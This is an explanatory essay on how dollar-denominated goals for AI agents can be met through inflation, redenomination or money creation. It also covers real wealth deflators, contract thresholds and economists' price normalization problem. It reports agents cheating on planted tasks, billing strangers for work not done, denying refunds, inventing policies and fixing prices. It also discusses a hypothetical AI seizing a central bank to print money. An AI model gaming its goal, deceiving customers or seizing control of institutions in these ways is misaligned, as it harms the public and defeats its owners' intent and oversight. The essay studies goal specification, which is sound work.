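# Nominal and Real Wealth Goals for AI Agents and the Inflation Loophole

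## Money, prices and a goal to work on

A nominal wealth goal is an instruction to an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, to reach a given sum of money or to make that sum as large as it can. The sum is counted in units of a currency, whatever those units can buy. A real wealth goal adjusts the sum for changes in prices, so that success depends on what the money can buy. Without this adjustment, an agent can meet its goal through a fall in the value of money, with no gain in purchasing power. This is the inflation loophole, which people discussing AI had noticed by 2008. A real goal closes it, but success then depends on a price index, the data behind the index and a valuation of whatever the agent owns, and a capable agent may find a way around any of these too.

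In *People Are Using AI Agents to Manage Their Investments*, Small (2026) describes members of the public who already let agents run their stock portfolios.

### Nominal and real wealth

A price index is a number that tracks the cost of a set of goods over time, relative to a base date. The list of goods, with the weight given to each, is the basket. If the basket cost $1,000 in the base month and costs $1,220 today, the index stands at 1.22. (Statistical offices usually set the base at 100 and would print 122. A base of 1 makes the arithmetic easier.)

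The best-known American index is the Consumer Price Index, or CPI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index Frequently Asked Questions* defines it as a measure of the average change in the prices that urban consumers pay for a market basket of goods and services. The Bureau bases the basket on what households report buying in a spending survey, and it uses the survey data in the index after a delay.

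Real wealth is then a simple division:

real wealth = W / P

Here W is nominal wealth and P is the price index, equal to 1 at the base date. An index used to convert nominal dollars to real dollars is called a deflator. The Bureau's *Handbook of Methods* lists this conversion among the official uses of the CPI, along with raising Social Security payments and adjusting tax brackets.

The Bureau's *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026* gives a current value for P of 1.22, with October 2021 as the base date. A firm that held $10 million in October 2021 and still holds $10 million five years later has lost nothing in nominal terms. In real terms it has $10 million / 1.22, or about $8.2 million in October 2021 dollars, a loss of 18%. It would need $12.2 million to have the same purchasing power as before.

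The numeraire is the good or unit in which all other values are expressed. In the calculation above it is the dollar, but it could be an ounce of gold or an hour of labour, and whether wealth has grown can depend on the choice. If a portfolio gains 22% in dollars while the dollar price of gold doubles, it has shrunk by 39% measured in gold.

Redenomination replaces a currency unit with a new one at a fixed rate, for example 1 new unit for 1,000,000 old ones. Somebody with 10 million old units then has 10 new ones, but every price is also divided by a million, so nobody is richer or poorer. Real wealth doesn't change as long as W and P are both in the same unit. If a written target of "100 million" doesn't name the unit, it becomes a million times harder to reach when read as new units but stays as hard as before when read as old ones.

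### Goals that stop and goals that do not

A wealth goal can be a threshold goal, which the agent meets once it reaches a stated sum, or a maximising goal, under which more money is always better. People often don't say which they mean. When Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a real shop, for example, the prompt said the task was to "generate profits", which a profit of one dollar would literally satisfy.

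A threshold goal is modest in one respect, since money beyond the threshold adds nothing to the score. But it can favor reckless gambles when an agent is behind its target. Suppose the target is $100 million, and the agent has $60 million and a year to go. A safe plan will bring the balance to $80 million. A gamble has a 5% chance of reaching $100 million and otherwise loses everything. Under a pure threshold goal, the safe plan scores zero and the gamble has a positive expected score, so the agent should gamble, though hardly any owner would want it to.

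An agent can also make up a shortfall by cheating. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) had language models record sales on the last day of a quarter. The valid sales could not add up to the quota, but the emails shown to the model also included invalid ones, such as a colleague's sale or a deal with too large a discount. The researchers counted a run as an exploit if the model reached its quota. This setting was among the three, out of eight, with the highest average exploit rates.

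A maximising goal has no threshold, so more dollars always count for more. For an agent that maximises expected dollars, a one-in-a-million chance of a balance of $1,000 trillion is worth $1 billion, ten times as much as a certain $100 million. No ordinary business could produce $1,000 trillion, but a change in the currency could, which makes nominal units a particularly poor choice for a maximising goal.

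In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested language models in simple, long-running control tasks and reported systematic failures that resemble those of a runaway optimiser. These results count against the common assumption that language models are safer in this respect because they began as predictors of text. Someone who writes a threshold into an agent's goal therefore cannot assume that the agent will follow it.

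### Why people choose money

Money is an attractive objective because it can be measured. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents in business, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year from a starting balance of $500. The model is told in its prompt that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance", so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of quality. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with an average of $15,514.70. The *Vending-Bench 2* page from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000.

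Money is also a general measure, since the same unit can score a snack business and a software company. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives an agent $1 million and a fictional software company, and grades it on cash on hand after 500 simulated days. Outside simulations, banks, accountants and tax offices already check the figures for their own reasons, so whoever sets the goal gets an audit almost for free.

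*Magical Categories* (2008), an essay by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, discusses how hard it is to specify human happiness to a machine. In the comments, one reader suggested that companies would build early AIs to maximise their own worth, and that "a utility function measured in dollars seems fairly unambiguous". (A utility function is a numerical score by which an agent ranks outcomes.) Another reader replied that dollars mean something to humans only as "tokens in a vast, partly consensual and partially reified game", and that teaching a machine what dollars are would be about as hard as teaching it to assess happiness.

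A bank balance is easy to measure, but it is only a stand-in for what it buys, and a stand-in invites specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In its stock example, designers wanted a simulated robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over. King Midas, another of its examples, had a wealth goal measured in gold. He wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then he could not eat.

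In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use a toy environment with three states to examine how much damage rewarding the stand-in can do. The agent usually stays in the first state, where the reward is zero. From there it can reach a stepping stone, where it receives a reward of −1 for each step it spends. From the stepping stone it can move to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the first state.

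If the prize is 100 and the average wait is 50 steps, an agent that always continues to the goal nets 99 every 52 steps, or about 1.9 per step. Suppose the designer makes the small mistake of crediting the stepping stone with 5, because good things tend to follow from being there. By this mistaken measure, continuing to the goal scores about 2 per step, while standing on the stepping stone forever scores 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and by the true measure it earns −1 at every step, the worst result the environment allows.

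Money is this kind of stepping stone, because people want it for what they can do with it later. The theorem covers only the toy environment, and it assumes that the agent can reach its goal only rarely and can stay on the stepping stone as long as it likes. A bank balance fits the second condition well. Some firms' real goals will fit the first condition better than others', so the result is better read as an explanation of the mechanism than as a forecast.

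Experiments with real money show how a dollar figure can differ from the goal it stands for, and what agents will do to increase that figure. The company Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each, with the directive to "make as much money as possible". The company's *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) records that one of them, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers over $12,000 for work it had not done, and that total revenue across the seven was zero.

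The gap can arise without any misconduct. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had models start real companies and compete for the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 15 businesses launched on November 30, 2026, ran for 77 hours, and all lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra won with an average loss of $89 and no sales, largely because it spent so little. The ranking was correct, but it provides almost no evidence about which model can run a business.

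### The firm and its $10 million

A firm could give an AI agent $10 million and either a threshold goal, "turn this into $100 million within ten years", or a maximising goal, "make it as large as possible".

Either sentence could be a serious goal. The first requires growth of about 26% a year, which is ambitious. That seems far beyond the agents that spent 77 hours selling party supplies and funeral programmes and lost money, but much stronger models will be following the same wording before the ten years are up.

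What the firm wants is more command over goods and services, lawfully gained. Both halves of that need stating, because neither instruction contains them.

Suppose the agent does nothing wrong and reaches $100 million on the last day, and prices rise over the decade at the same rate as in the five years to October 2026. Then P is 1.22 × 1.22, or about 1.49, and the $100 million is worth about $67 million in the dollars the firm started with. The firm has 6.7 times its original purchasing power rather than ten times, and ordinary inflation accounts for about a third of the $100 million.

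Adjusting a wealth goal for inflation does not ensure that the wealth is "lawfully gained". Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports on a study in which Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School had 20 commercial models run a simulated vending business for a year and maximise profit. The researchers neither told the agents to cut legal corners nor forbade it. Agents denied refunds by passing off defects as normal variation, invented company policies to avoid returns, and fixed prices with competitors. One three-member cartel named itself the Bay Street Triumvirate. Soltes interprets the logs as showing that the agents' behaviour was deliberate.

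A modern agent that exploits a badly worded target probably knows what the firm meant, so adding a sentence that forbids tricks may not stop it. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) planted opportunities to cheat in a range of tasks where the context made it plain that the user expected honest work. Overall cheating rates for nine current agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next action. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt could lower the rates substantially but did not reliably prevent cheating. The environments were built to tempt agents, so these rates do not show how often an agent would cheat in ordinary work. They do suggest that a firm with $10 million at stake should not rely on the agent's goodwill to make up for a badly worded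 target.

There is a plainer obstacle as well. "More command over goods and services" is not yet a number, and nobody can tell whether the agent has succeeded until somebody turns it into one. Writing out the formula in full shows where the decisions lie. An agent seldom holds only cash, so W is a sum over everything it owns, each quantity q multiplied by a price p:

real wealth = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … ) / P

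The author of the goal has five choices to make.

1. The unit. Dollars are the obvious candidate, but a share of some total, a physical good or an hour of labour could take their place.
2. The basket and the formula that combines its prices into P. A household's basket holds groceries and rent. The firm may care more about engineers' wages and computing power, whose prices can move quite differently.
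3. The source of the data. Somebody has to collect the prices, publish them on time and decide what happens if the series changes or stops.
4. The valuation of assets. A bank deposit has a clear value. A private company that last sold a handful of shares two years ago does not, and the agent may itself be the one who trades next.
5. The quantities that the goal gives the agent a reason to influence. Every symbol in the formula is a possible lever: the agent can raise real wealth by acquiring more, by pushing up the price of what it already holds, or by bringing down P.

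The fifth choice is easy to overlook because it has no term of its own in the formula and because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, designers commonly assume that the agent's actions cannot affect the task specification. That assumption holds in a sealed simulator but not outside one, where the prices in the formula come from markets in which the agent is buying and selling.

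## Testing a goal stated in currency

An agent can score well on either version of the firm's instruction because prices have risen, because it has obtained newly created money, or because the currency unit has changed. These routes differ considerably in how likely they are and whom they harm.

### Waiting for prices to rise

Suppose the agent puts the whole $10 million into farmland, and the price of the land rises exactly as fast as prices in general. The firm gets no richer in real terms, since the land always exchanges for the same quantity of other goods. Its dollar value climbs all the same. If inflation runs at a rate r per period, the number of periods until that value has risen tenfold is

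t = ln 10 / ln(1 + r)

| Inflation | Time for prices to rise tenfold |
|---|---|
| 3% a year | 78 years |
| 4.1% a year (the American average for the five years to October 2026) | 58 years |
| 26% a year | 10 years |
| 50% a month | 5.7 months |
| Germany in October 1923, when prices rose nearly 300-fold in a month | under two weeks |

A goal without a deadline is the easiest to meet through inflation. At 3% inflation, which most people would call normal, it takes 78 years, and an AI agent can perhaps wait that long. The firm's ten-year deadline rules that out, because inflation would have to average 26% a year to meet the goal on its own.

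The American CPI has never come close to that in any ten-year period, but other currencies have done far worse. Argentine prices rose more than tenfold between the end of 2020 and the end of January 2024. The table's rate of 50% a month is the threshold the economist Phillip Cagan set for hyperinflation in 1956.

Inflation doesn't increase a cash balance, so to benefit from inflation the agent has to hold something other than money, such as land, commodities or a business that can raise its prices. It can also owe money, because inflation reduces the burden of a debt fixed in dollars.

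Debt lets the agent reach the target with much less inflation. Suppose it borrows $40 million for ten years at a fixed 5%, with the interest added to the loan, and buys $50 million of land (ignoring rent). The debt grows to $65.2 million. For the firm to be worth $100 million after repaying it, the land must sell for $165.2 million, or 3.3 times its purchase price. Inflation of 12.7% a year would raise the price that much, which is about half the rate needed without the loan.

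In this case the firm does gain real wealth. With prices 3.3 times as high, its $100 million buys what $30 million bought at the start, so it has tripled its purchasing power at the lender's expense. But if inflation continues at the recent American rate, the firm ends with $9.3 million, and if prices don't rise at all, it ends $15 million in debt. An agent in that position has a strong incentive to cause inflation if it can.

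Taxes work in the opposite direction. If the firm bought land for $10 million without borrowing, sold it for $100 million after prices rose tenfold, and paid 21% tax on the $90 million gain, it would keep $81.1 million. That buys what $8.1 million used to buy, so the agent would have multiplied the firm's money by about eight while leaving the firm poorer in real terms.

### Getting hold of new money

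The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, creates dollars by adding to the balances that banks hold with it. If some of those dollars went to the agent, its balance would rise at once, with no need for land or loans. An extra $90 million is less than a hundredth of one percent of the dollar notes in circulation, so prices would hardly move. The firm would have a real gain, paid for by everyone else who holds dollars. The objection at this scale is that the gain is theft. The gain becomes an illusion only when the sums are large enough to push up prices.

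In 1925 the Portuguese businessman Artur Alves Reis used forged contracts to persuade Waterlow & Sons, a London firm that printed notes for the Bank of Portugal, to print 200,000 notes of 500 escudos each, worth 100 million escudos at face value. An agent told to acquire "100 million escudos" would have met its goal when it received those notes. Alves Reis used the proceeds to found a bank and began buying shares in the Bank of Portugal, which was then privately owned and could have covered up the fraud. A newspaper exposed him that December, before he gained control of the central bank.

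An agent with a maximising goal has no reason to stop at 100 million. Two people argued about that case in 2008 in the comments on *Magical Categories*. One defended wealth as an objective for an AI, arguing that wealth measures access to resources, so people who distrust their country's currency could convert wealth into gold, silver or barrels of oil and count those.

The critic thought this missed the point. An AI that maximises its wealth in US dollars can do astronomically better by taking over the Federal Reserve than by any amount of commerce. If its utility function defines dollars as whatever the Reserve issues, the AI needs to keep only as much of the institution as the definition requires. It can then have the Reserve issue 3^^^3 dollars. (The notation stands for a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. No physical quantity is anywhere near it.)

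The critic thought that switching to oil did not help, because the AI could set up an oil bank and issue vouchers, each convertible into one barrel, for far more oil than the bank held. The AI would then have 3^^^3 units of account. A basket of many goods had a different weakness. Some goods, such as new paintings by Van Gogh, are no longer available at any price, and a measure of wealth that includes one could break down.

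The defender replied that the vouchers would be worthless because everyone, including the AI, would realise that the market would not redeem them. The critic answered that the bank will exchange any particular voucher, so each one individually can have the market price of a barrel. People value the gold in Fort Knox this way, multiplying the market price per ounce by the number of ounces, although nobody could sell all of it without making the price fall sharply. Both were right about the vouchers, and which of them describes the AI's behaviour depends on how the goal values a large holding.

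They also disagreed about what sort of failure this was. The defender saw it as an economic version of the wirehead fallacy, the assumption that any capable AI would tamper with its own reward signal, as a rat might press a lever wired to the pleasure centre of its brain. The defender cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that AIs will try to prevent "counterfeit utility". On this view, an AI that wants wealth has no use for a pile of meaningless dollars.

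The critic denied that this was wireheading, because the AI that prints dollars changes the world so that the quantity named in its goal really does go up, rather than adjusting a reward counter. A system will guard against counterfeits, but it uses its current utility function to decide what counts as one, so this doesn't help designers who wrote down the wrong function.

The critic has the stronger argument here, and the distinction matters in practice. A firm that worries about tampering will secure the record of the balance and have an outsider audit it. Those measures would catch an agent that edits its own score, but not one that had gained control of the currency's issuer, because the auditor would find every dollar present and genuine.

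In a separate discussion, another commenter called hyperinflation money's equivalent of wireheading. Someone replied that it would be absurd to speak of a government printing unlimited utility. That is correct about what people value, but a government can print unlimited utility for an agent whose utility function is a count of dollars.

The defender's last answer was that the AI was supposed to maximise actual access to real resources, not an internal register that stands for them. An AI with that goal would have no reason to print money. But the instruction "maximise dollars" does not give it that goal, and the critic's argument was that defining "access to resources" precisely takes a huge number of value-laden decisions.

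The defender thought the precision was unnecessary because measuring wealth by the grams of gold it could buy would work pretty well. A more careful designer could use a portfolio of every chemical element, plus space and energy, weighted by expected need. A billionaire would hardly mind having slightly more gold than he could use.

This reply is reasonable for an agent of modest power, because a poor choice of weights would cost its owner only a little money. It is a poor reply for a powerful maximiser, which will look for where the measure differs most from the intention and put its effort there. The example of 3^^^3 dollars exaggerates that tendency, but it shows which plan the goal's wording ranks highest, whether or not the scenario is likely.

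### Changing the unit

A redenomination could let an agent meet a nominal goal without gaining any wealth, since a government can multiply everyone's balance with a single law. In practice, most redenominations remove zeros and so reduce balances. On January 1, 2005, Turkey replaced 1,000,000 lira with one new lira. In 2009 it dropped the word "new", so the currency has its old name again, but each lira is worth 1,000,000 of the pre-2005 lira.

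If an agent had a target of 100 million lira and kept reading those words literally after the reform, its target rose from around $75 to around $75 million. An agent trying to maximise its lira would have seen a holding of 60 million become 60 overnight, a loss of 99.9999% by its own count. Such an agent has a strong reason to resist a harmless administrative change, for example by lobbying against it or moving its holdings into another currency beforehand.

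Under the law of money, the state that issues a currency defines its unit, and when it replaces the unit, it also sets the rate for converting old sums into new ones. Existing debts and contracts convert at that rate without being rewritten. A Turkish debt of 100 million old lira became a debt of 100 new lira. When the euro replaced the German mark, references to marks in existing contracts became references to euros, at 1.95583 marks to the euro. An AI agent's goal is neither a debt nor a contract, so the rule applies to it only if the goal's author writes it in.

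The loophole lies in currency reforms that replace each old unit with more than one new unit, and a few have taken place. In 1966 Australia replaced each pound with two dollars. An agent that measured its wealth in "units of the national currency" would have doubled it that morning. A doubling is small, but a state under an agent's influence could choose any ratio.

An agent could also meet the target without a currency reform by counting in a weaker currency with the same name. Jamaica's currency is also called the dollar, and in 2025 one US dollar bought about 160 of them. If the firm's instruction says only "$100 million", the $10 million it hands over is already worth 1.6 billion Jamaican dollars, and the agent can report success on the first day. No current model would be confused about which dollar an American firm means, but an agent that is behind its target may look for a reading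 that lets it finish. Adding "US" to the instruction rules out this reading.

The author can close these loopholes in one sentence by naming the currency and the date and stating that any successor unit counts at the official conversion rate. The agent can still wait for inflation to make the target easier to reach, because the law of money converts units but does not compensate anyone for lost purchasing power. Lawyers call this principle nominalism. A debtor who owes 100 marks discharges the debt by paying 100 marks, whatever those marks buy on the day.

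Germany's hyperinflation was an extreme case of that principle. A US dollar cost 4.2 marks before the First World War and 4.2 trillion in late November 1923. A target of 100 million marks, worth about $24 million before the war, was then worth less than a hundredth of a cent. In 1924 the Reichsmark replaced the old mark at a rate of one to a trillion, which turned a pre-war mortgage of 100,000 marks into a debt of one ten-millionth of a Reichsmark, far less than the smallest coin.

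The courts did not accept this. In November 1923 Germany's highest court refused to let a borrower pay off an old mortgage at face value in worthless paper marks, and a law of 1925 restored most mortgages to 25% of their original gold value. The borrower with the 100,000-mark mortgage therefore owed 25,000 Reichsmarks. German judges could consider what the parties had meant by the number. An agent that works only from the number has nobody to correct its reading unless its owners keep the power to step in.

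### Dollar targets in real agreements

Fixed sums remain common even in very large contracts. In two recent ones, sophisticated parties drafted extensive terms around a fixed sum without asking what it would be worth in the future.

For years, Microsoft was due to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter describes as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That description is too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 press report about an undisclosed 2023 agreement, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

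The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the same agreement slightly differently, with the money added to the test of outperforming humans rather than replacing it. Neither account mentions an inflation adjustment. The parties did not publish the contract, so it is not publicly known whether it included one.

If the threshold was not adjusted for inflation, the definition of AGI would have become easier to meet every year, even for a system whose abilities stayed the same. A decade of inflation at the recent American rate would take about a third off the real value of the $100 billion, as it would for the firm's $100 million. The lower real threshold would have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense. It is odd for a test of machine intelligence to depend partly on monetary policy, but the effect is small compared with the uncertainty over whether OpenAI would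 reach such profits at all.

The test no longer appears to apply. Under terms OpenAI published in October 2025, Microsoft still had exclusive rights until AGI, though an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In February 2026 the two companies said the contractual definition still had not changed. In April OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement, under which Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive and runs through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean the end of the AGI clause, which seems right, since the April terms attach no consequence to reaching AGI.

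Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported another revision in July, but the April terms already included the loss of exclusivity he describes. Those terms also capped OpenAI's total payments. If the cap is a fixed dollar amount, inflation will cause OpenAI to reach it sooner too.

Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) includes the full agreement for chief executive Elon Musk's pay award, which shareholders approved in November 2025. Musk can earn about 424 million shares in twelve equal blocks over ten years. Each block has a milestone for market capitalisation (the share price times the number of shares), and the milestones run from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion. The company's average market capitalisation over six months and its average over thirty days must both reach the milestone, so a brief spike in the share price is not enough.

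The agreement raises the dollar milestones if Tesla makes a large acquisition and lowers them if it spins off a large part of its business. It also makes allowances for wars, pandemics and new regulations that delay Tesla's products, but it does not adjust anything for inflation.

Tesla's market value was about $1 trillion, according to a news article in its proxy materials. Reaching the last milestone, $8.5 trillion in ten years, therefore requires growth of about 24% a year. If prices keep rising at the recent American rate, that $8.5 trillion will be worth $5.7 trillion in 2025 dollars, and real growth of 19% a year will be enough. That is still formidable growth. Inflation alone would not meet even the first milestone unless prices doubled in a decade.

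The agreement also fixes a less visible dollar amount, which matters more. Musk is supposed to profit only from the rise in the share price after the grant, so Tesla deducts $334.09, the price on the day of the grant, for each share that vests. If all the shares vest after ten years, the deduction comes to $142 billion, but at the same rate of inflation that is worth only $95 billion in 2025 dollars. Musk would gain the difference, about $47 billion, from inflation alone.

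Other parts of the award are less vulnerable to inflation. Each block also requires Musk to have met a growing number of operational milestones, from any one of twelve for the first block to all twelve for the last. Eight are profit targets in dollars, which inflation makes easier to reach. The other four are physical counts, such as 20 million vehicles and a million robots delivered, which inflation does not raise. Because only eight milestones are in dollars, the ninth and later blocks ordinarily require at least one physical count.

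Musk does not run the Federal Reserve, so inflation could help him reach the dollar targets, but he cannot create it for that purpose. The agreement lets Tesla's directors interpret the operational milestones in line with the milestones' intended objectives, but they cannot raise the dollar targets in response to soaring prices without Musk's signature. A firm that gives an AI agent a dollar target should keep the right to restate it without the agent's consent.

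## Finding out whether the agent can move prices

An agent too small to affect the price index P will usually choose the same action whether it maximises nominal wealth W or real wealth W / P, but an agent that can push P up may choose opposite actions under the two goals. So whoever writes the goal should find out how far the agent can move prices before working on the details of a deflator.

### An agent that takes prices as given

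Economists call an agent a price-taker if it is too small for its actions to change the prices it faces. Suppose a price-taker can choose between a plan that ends with $12 million and one that ends with $11 million, and everybody knows that P will be 1.22 at the end. In real terms the plans yield $9.8 million and $9.0 million. Their order stays the same because both figures are divided by the same positive number, and this holds for any number of plans. It also holds for gambles, because the expected value of W / P is the expected value of W divided by 1.22. The deflator therefore changes the figure the firm reads at the end but not the agent's choice.

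The choice between nominal and real terms matters for a threshold goal, which is harder to reach in real terms. But if the firm knows the future price level, P, it can set the same real target in nominal terms. That target would be $149 million if prices rise for ten years at the recent American rate.

In practice nobody knows P ten years ahead, so the two goals can differ even for a price-taker. Suppose prices are equally likely to stay the same or double, and the agent can put the firm's $10 million into either a bank deposit or commodities. Ignoring interest, the deposit will be worth $10 million in either case. The commodities will be worth $7 million if prices stay the same and $15 million if they double.

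The commodities have the higher expected value in dollars, $11 million against $10 million, but the deposit has the higher expected value in real terms. In today's money, the deposit will be worth either $10 million or $5 million, an average of $7.5 million, while the commodities will be worth $7 million or $7.5 million, an average of $7.25 million. The rankings differ because the commodities bring in most of their dollars when a dollar buys half as much.

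Most owners would also care about risk, and in real terms the deposit is much the riskier of the two. Economists usually describe an aversion to risk with a utility function that rises more and more slowly as wealth grows. A common choice is

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where a higher γ means more caution and γ = 0 means indifference to risk. At γ = 1 the formula breaks down and the logarithm of x takes its place. The agent's choice between the deposit and the commodities depends on γ as follows:

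| Attitude to risk | Choice under a nominal goal | Choice under a real goal |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent (γ = 0) | Commodities | Deposit |
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | Commodities | Commodities |
| More cautious (γ = 2) | Deposit | Commodities |

Under logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the two goals rank a price-taker's options identically. This is because log(W / P) = log W − log P, and a price-taker cannot change log P, so subtracting it lowers the value of every option by the same amount. For other values of γ, an extra dollar is worth W^(−γ) to an agent with a nominal goal and W^(−γ) × P^(γ−1) to an agent with a real one. If γ is below 1, the second factor shrinks as prices rise, so the agent with the real goal avoids assets that pay off during inflation. If γ is above 1, the factor grows, so the agent seeks out those assets as insurance.

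For a price-taker, the choice between a nominal and a real goal mainly affects how the agent hedges against inflation. A poor choice can cost the firm money, but it gives the agent no reason to interfere with prices.

### An agent that can change P

Suppose the agent has two options. Option A is a good year of ordinary business, which raises the firm's $10 million by 20% and leaves prices unchanged. Option B is a scheme that multiplies the firm's nominal wealth by 8 and all prices by 10, which an agent might manage if it controlled the currency's issuer.

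| | Nominal wealth W | Price index P | Real wealth W / P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $12 million | 1 | $12 million |
| Option B | $80 million | 10 | $8 million |

An agent with a nominal goal picks B, which leaves the firm a fifth poorer than it started and makes everyone else's cash lose 90% of its value. An agent with a real goal picks A. The two goals no longer lead to the same choice under logarithmic utility, because log P now differs between the options.

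The agent rejects Option B under a real goal only because prices rise so much. If they rose sixfold, the $80 million would buy what $13.3 million buys today, and the agent would pick B under either goal. So a real goal does not reward inflation that leaves the firm no better off, but it can still reward inflation that enriches the firm at other people's expense.

Few agents will be offered anything like option B. A more ordinary way to move P is to raise the price of a good in the basket. If a good has a weight of 2% in the basket and its only seller raises the price by 50%, P rises by 1%. All of the seller's owners' money then buys about 1% less, and a seller that maximises real wealth subtracts that loss from its gain, while one that maximises dollars ignores it.

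An agent's influence on a price index depends on its share of the basket, so the same agent can be a price-taker under one deflator and have influence under another. A firm with $10 million has no noticeable effect on the CPI, but it might well move an index built from the wages of a few hundred specialised engineers.

### The price normalization problem

Economists ran into the same difficulty, which they call the price normalization problem, when they modelled large firms in general equilibrium. General equilibrium models work out all the prices and incomes in an economy together, but they determine only relative prices, for example that a bottle of wine exchanges for five bushels of wheat. To state prices as numbers, the modeller has to choose a normalization, usually by setting the price of one good, the numeraire, to 1.

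The choice of numeraire, the unit in which profit is measured, is harmless if every firm is a price-taker. In 1972 Jean Gabszewicz and Jean-Philippe Vial pointed out that it matters once firms can influence prices. Maximising profit in one numeraire is then a different objective from maximising it in another.

A made-up winery shows why. It costs the winery one bushel of wheat to make a bottle, and at a price of p bushels it sells 10 − p bottles. Its profit in wheat is (p − 1)(10 − p). Its profit in wine is that amount divided by p, since each bottle sells for p bushels.

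| Price in bushels | Bottles sold | Profit in bushels | Profit in bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16 | 6.84 | 14.8 | 4.68 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 3.68 |

If the winery counts its profit in wheat, its best price is 5.5 bushels. If it counts in wine, its best price is 3.16 bushels, because a higher wine price reduces the number of bottles that the profit can buy. The technology and customers are the same in both cases, but the best prices differ because converting between the units means multiplying or dividing by the price p, which the winery controls.

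Willenbockel (2004), in *The Price Normalisation Problem in General Equilibrium Models with Oligopoly Power*, cites examples by Volker Böhm and Birgit Grodal in which virtually every feasible production plan is an equilibrium under some normalization. Someone who could choose the unit in such an economy could therefore bring about almost any feasible production plan.

Maximizing profit may not serve the owners, whatever unit profit is measured in. In another of Willenbockel's examples, everyone in the economy owns an equal share of a monopoly. The owners are also the customers, and they lose more from a high price as buyers than they gain as owners. The monopoly serves them best by selling at cost and making no profit.

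A firm that tells an agent to maximise dollars has chosen a numeraire, even if it did not think of the instruction that way. The firm need not consider that choice further as long as the agent is a price-taker. But if the agent has market power, the firm needs a better reason for choosing dollars than that it keeps its accounts in them.

### Real wealth maximization

Egbert Dierker and Birgit Grodal proposed a solution in 1999, which they called real wealth maximization. They let the owners' own purchases determine what a profit is worth. Dierker, Dierker and Grodal (2000), in *Objectives of an Imperfectly Competitive Firm*, apply it to a monopolist that sells a single product for units of another good, as the winery does. They test a price in three steps:

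1. Work out the owners' total wealth at that price, which is whatever they had already plus the firm's profit.
2. Work out what the owners would buy with that wealth.
3. Look for another price at which the owners could afford the same purchases and have something left over. If there is one, reject the price under test.

A price that passes maximises the owners' real wealth. In symbols, if the owners buy x₀ bushels and x₁ bottles at the price p, the test rejects p when some other price p′ satisfies

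x₀ + p′x₁ < W(p′)

where W(p′) is the owners' wealth, in bushels, at the price p′.

Suppose the owners of the winery always buy one bottle between them. At a price of 5.5 bushels the profit is 20.25 bushels, which leaves them with 14.75 after they pay for the bottle. At a price of 5 the profit is only 20 bushels, but they have 15 left. So 5.5, the price that maximises profit in wheat, fails the test, while 5 passes because no other price would leave the owners with their bottle and more than 15 bushels.

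The choice of numeraire does not affect the result, because changing the unit multiplies the cost of the purchases and the owners' wealth by the same factor. The method resembles computing W / P with a deflator P whose basket is whatever the owners buy.

The more of a firm's product its owners buy, the further the firm should depart from ordinary profit maximisation. Dierker and colleagues show that, at a real wealth maximum, the rate at which profit rises with the price equals the quantity of the product that the owners buy. The winery's owners would do best by charging the full 5.5 bushels if they bought no wine, but 4 bushels if they bought three bottles.

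The method treats the owners as a single group, but they can disagree. Suppose two people own the winery equally and only one of them drinks. If the price rises slightly from 5 bushels, profit grows by the same amount as the price, and each owner receives half of the increase. The drinker also pays the full increase on the bottle, and so loses as much as the other owner gains. A price of 5 maximizes the owners' combined real wealth, but the drinker would prefer a lower price and the other owner a higher one.

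Dierker and colleagues therefore also ask whether a price is efficient for the owners. A price is efficient if no other price would let the owners buy a set of goods that they could share out to make every one of them better off. The sharing is hypothetical. They prove that the prices that maximize real wealth are the same as the efficient prices if the owners' combined surplus is concave, meaning that each further rise in the price benefits the owners less than the one before. Without that condition the two sets of prices can differ, and the paper includes an example with several real wealth maxima, all of them inefficient.

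Sometimes there is no real wealth maximum. The test judges each price by what the owners buy at that price, so the standard changes with the price and the comparisons can form a cycle. A price of 5 might improve on 4, 6 on 5, and 4 on 6. An agent that took every improvement would then never settle on a price. Dierker and Grodal showed that a maximum does exist if the profit function is concave, as the winery's is, or if the owners' total demand meets conditions that rule out cycles.

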